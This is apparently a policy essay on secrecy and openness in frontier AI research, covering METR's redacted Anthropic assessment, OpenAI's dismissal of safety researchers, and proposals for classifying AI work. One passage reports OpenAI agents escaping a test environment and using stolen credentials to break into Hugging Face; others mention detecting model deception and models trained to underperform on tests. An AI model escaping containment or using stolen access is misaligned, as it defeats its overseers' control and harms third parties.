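In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave METR extensive private data in return for the right to redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason was commercial, but it also partly concerned security, since some of those developers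 are Chinese.

The redactions kept useful information from the public. In August, Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, which put the central estimate just below two. In that version, the company said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

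The public statement was accurate, but it left out how close the company thought it was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material, so readers at least know where the gaps are. NSDD-189 has no such safeguard. Corson's panel had wanted the government to keep a similar record of its restrictions on universities.

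Employees are in a weaker position than an outside evaluator with a written agreement. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

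OpenAI and the safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the dismissals. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

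Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. The researchers may have broken a reasonable policy, OpenAI may have stretched a policy to cover ordinary safety work, or both. A company needs some rule against giving away its secrets, and an outside evaluator could leak them. But OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty.

The 2009 order on government classification protects people who challenge a classification from retribution and gives them a right of appeal, but it does not help an employee whose company has labelled a safety finding confidential. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. If so, the company may also hear less about its own faults. Bell's six months of secrecy about the transistor delayed other physicists, whereas if a laboratory conceals a dangerous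 fault in a model, other companies may repeat the mistake and the model's users bear the risk.

### Corson's criteria applied to three items

NSDD-189 gives officials no test for choosing which research to restrict, but the Corson panel's criteria provide one once China replaces the Soviet Union in them. The panel warned in 1982 that leakage to other countries "might overshadow the Soviet dimension" in time, although American policy then was to help China modernise its industry.

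The first criterion is that the technology is advancing quickly and soon finds applications. Almost everything at a frontier laboratory meets this criterion, so distinguishing between cases depends on the other three.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, might identify a pattern of activity that appears when a model is deceiving its user. This finding would have no direct military use, and it would help people inspect models more than produce them. An army would like its AI systems to be honest, but a significant near-term military advantage is hard to see. Researchers abroad can also study openly published models and may find the same pattern. The work fails at least two of the criteria and should stay open. A finding that showed how to switch off a model's safeguards would need a separate judgement, because its use would be quite different.

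A training method that produces an equally good model with half the computing power is a much harder case. It has civil and military uses and is plainly a production technique, so it meets the second criterion. It might also bring a rival a large benefit. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Outside estimates of the computing used had usually been too high. A Chinese company short of advanced chips could use the method to get twice as much training from the chips it had.

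It is unclear whether the benefit would be military or how soon it would come. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a method alone will not make a laboratory competitive. An official would have to explain what the Chinese armed forces could do with the resulting model that they could not do already.

The decisive question is again whether a method is available abroad. The best openly available models are Chinese, and they trail the leading American ones by some months. This suggests that Chinese laboratories discover or copy important methods fairly quickly, although they may also catch up partly by training on the answers of American models. An American method could therefore meet all four criteria when it is discovered and fail the last one within a year. Any restriction would need to expire within months, so classification, which normally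 lasts 10 years, would last far too long.

The weights of a leading model meet the criteria most easily. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws has direct military uses, and a thief with enough computing power could run the model at once without learning how the company built it. The advantage lasts until a foreign laboratory produces something as good. Anthropic's tests in June showed that a Chinese model could reproduce one attack, which is weak evidence that it could replace Fable 5 for other purposes.

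The panel's condition about friendly countries also applies here. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's Gemini models under the United Kingdom, so an American official would have to ask whether all the places where engineers handle the weights are equally secure.

The panel's criteria suit model weights much better than its remedies do. A 60-day manuscript review is useless for a file that a company either keeps secret or releases. While the company keeps the weights secret, the danger is theft, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that protecting them from foreign adversaries would require unprecedented security. The government can do little once the company releases them. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that action after a release may fail, particularly with open models.

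### Proposals for secrecy and openness

Current proposals differ mainly over who should decide what stays secret. NSPM-11 relies on companies to protect their own secrets and offers them help. Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, would keep fundamental research open by default. Executive Order 14409 has the government examine new models for a limited time before release. Mark and Scher explain how Congress could authorize the government to classify AI research. The table shows how each proposal fares on five points that caused problems during the Cold War. The second row combines Simon's principle with what Anthropic and METR have tried.

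| Proposal | Scope | Who decides | Time limit | Record | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company secrecy with government help | Whatever the company wants to protect | The company | As long as the company likes | Only if the company agrees to one | None outside the company |
| Open safety research and outside evaluators | Safety findings and measurements, but not training methods | The company, unless a law requires disclosure | Depends on the company | Evaluators can report what it withheld | None for an employee who wants to publish |
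| Review before release | Models above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Officials, if the company takes part | Up to 30 days | No required public summary | The company can decline |
| New power to classify, on the nuclear model | Research that an agency treats as sensitive | An agency with authority from Congress | Until the agency declassifies it | Public list of declassified subjects | The courts |

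Companies need no new law to keep their methods secret, and they have a strong motive to hide them from rivals. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that government help under NSPM-11 would include joint protocols against theft and copying. The company would stay in charge and gain access to government expertise on foreign spies.

Scientists have sometimes kept important secrets without any law requiring it. Mark and Scher recount how Leo Szilard and other physicists began withholding papers on nuclear research in 1940. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Withholding a single result can therefore matter a great deal, but in this case the effect depended on the German mistake. By contrast,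 a Chinese AI laboratory that tests a promising training method is likely to notice if it works.

When secrecy is voluntary, a company also protects the information that is valuable to it, which may not be the information that is dangerous to everyone else. It might hide an embarrassing safety result and publish a powerful method to attract researchers. Government help in preventing theft would not correct either choice.

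Simon's policy of "smart openness", which adds targeted safeguards for a few sensitive fields, is the closest of the four to the 1985 bargain. It would suit the interpretability finding well. Its weakness is that a private laboratory may refuse to publish a paper even if the government promises not to restrict it.

Outside evaluators could make up for some of that. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams and let them report incidents. The researchers OpenAI dismissed similarly urged it to honour its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

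Publishing measurements is sensible because the public can learn about a model's abilities from them without competitors learning how to match those abilities. Measurements can still be misleading, however. Pretraining loss, for example, does not capture anything a model learns in later training. All these arrangements also depend on the company's consent, so they are most likely to fail when the findings are bad.

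A time-limited review resembles what Corson's panel wanted for the gray area, since the government reviews the model first and the company keeps the right to release it. The Congressional Research Service notes that, before the executive order, Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models ahead of release. Industry complaints stopped a stricter version of the order two weeks before Trump signed the final one, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

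Laboratories now release new models about every 49 days, so a full 30-day review would take up more than half of the usual interval, even though it is half as long as the panel's 60 days. That delay may be acceptable for a model with dangerous abilities, but it would be a heavy burden for a small improvement, so the threshold for requiring a review matters a great deal.

The threshold is secret, and Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that smaller companies and academics cannot learn what it is or whether officials apply it consistently. The order gives Congress's auditors no role and requires no unclassified summary. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a British critique, argues that decisions about who may use these models are moving from open politics into national security. The government has a fair reason to hide the details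 of a hacking test, since a company could train its model to do badly on it. But that does not justify hiding how many models the government has reviewed, how long the reviews took or how often it asked for changes.

Another gap in the review is that it covers only finished models, so a company could publish a training method without showing it to anyone first. A new power to classify such methods would close that gap, and Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. They compare advanced chips to fissile material and new algorithms to nuclear science.

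Mark and Scher acknowledge that an order forbidding a scientist to publish is a prior restraint, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. It could rarely show this for a method that halves the cost of training, because the harm would depend on what somebody later did with the method. Weights are easier to regulate. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect them, since they instruct a machine and people cannot read them, whereas engineers write and discuss training algorithms much as they do other text.

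The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a country that learns how a bomb works still needs uranium or plutonium, which are hard to get. Mark and Scher acknowledge that AI development faces much lower physical barriers and that people can share AI research from a personal computer. Zhang and Henderson doubt that secrecy works well even for nuclear designs. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if an ordinary person can get similar help from an AI model, governments may do better to concentrate on later steps than on the information itself.

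Speed would be another problem. Under ordinary procedure, White House officials may take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public usually has up to 60 days to comment, and the final version may need another 90 days of review. If each stage takes that long, the process lasts 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. In that time a leading laboratory would release about five models.

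Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt the new agency from much of this procedure. That would let it act before its rules went out of date, but it would also remove one of the few checks that have worked. Public comments helped defeat the Commerce Department's plan to tighten the deemed-export rule. An agency with emergency powers over AI research could put a similarly mistaken rule into force before people who understood the problem could object.
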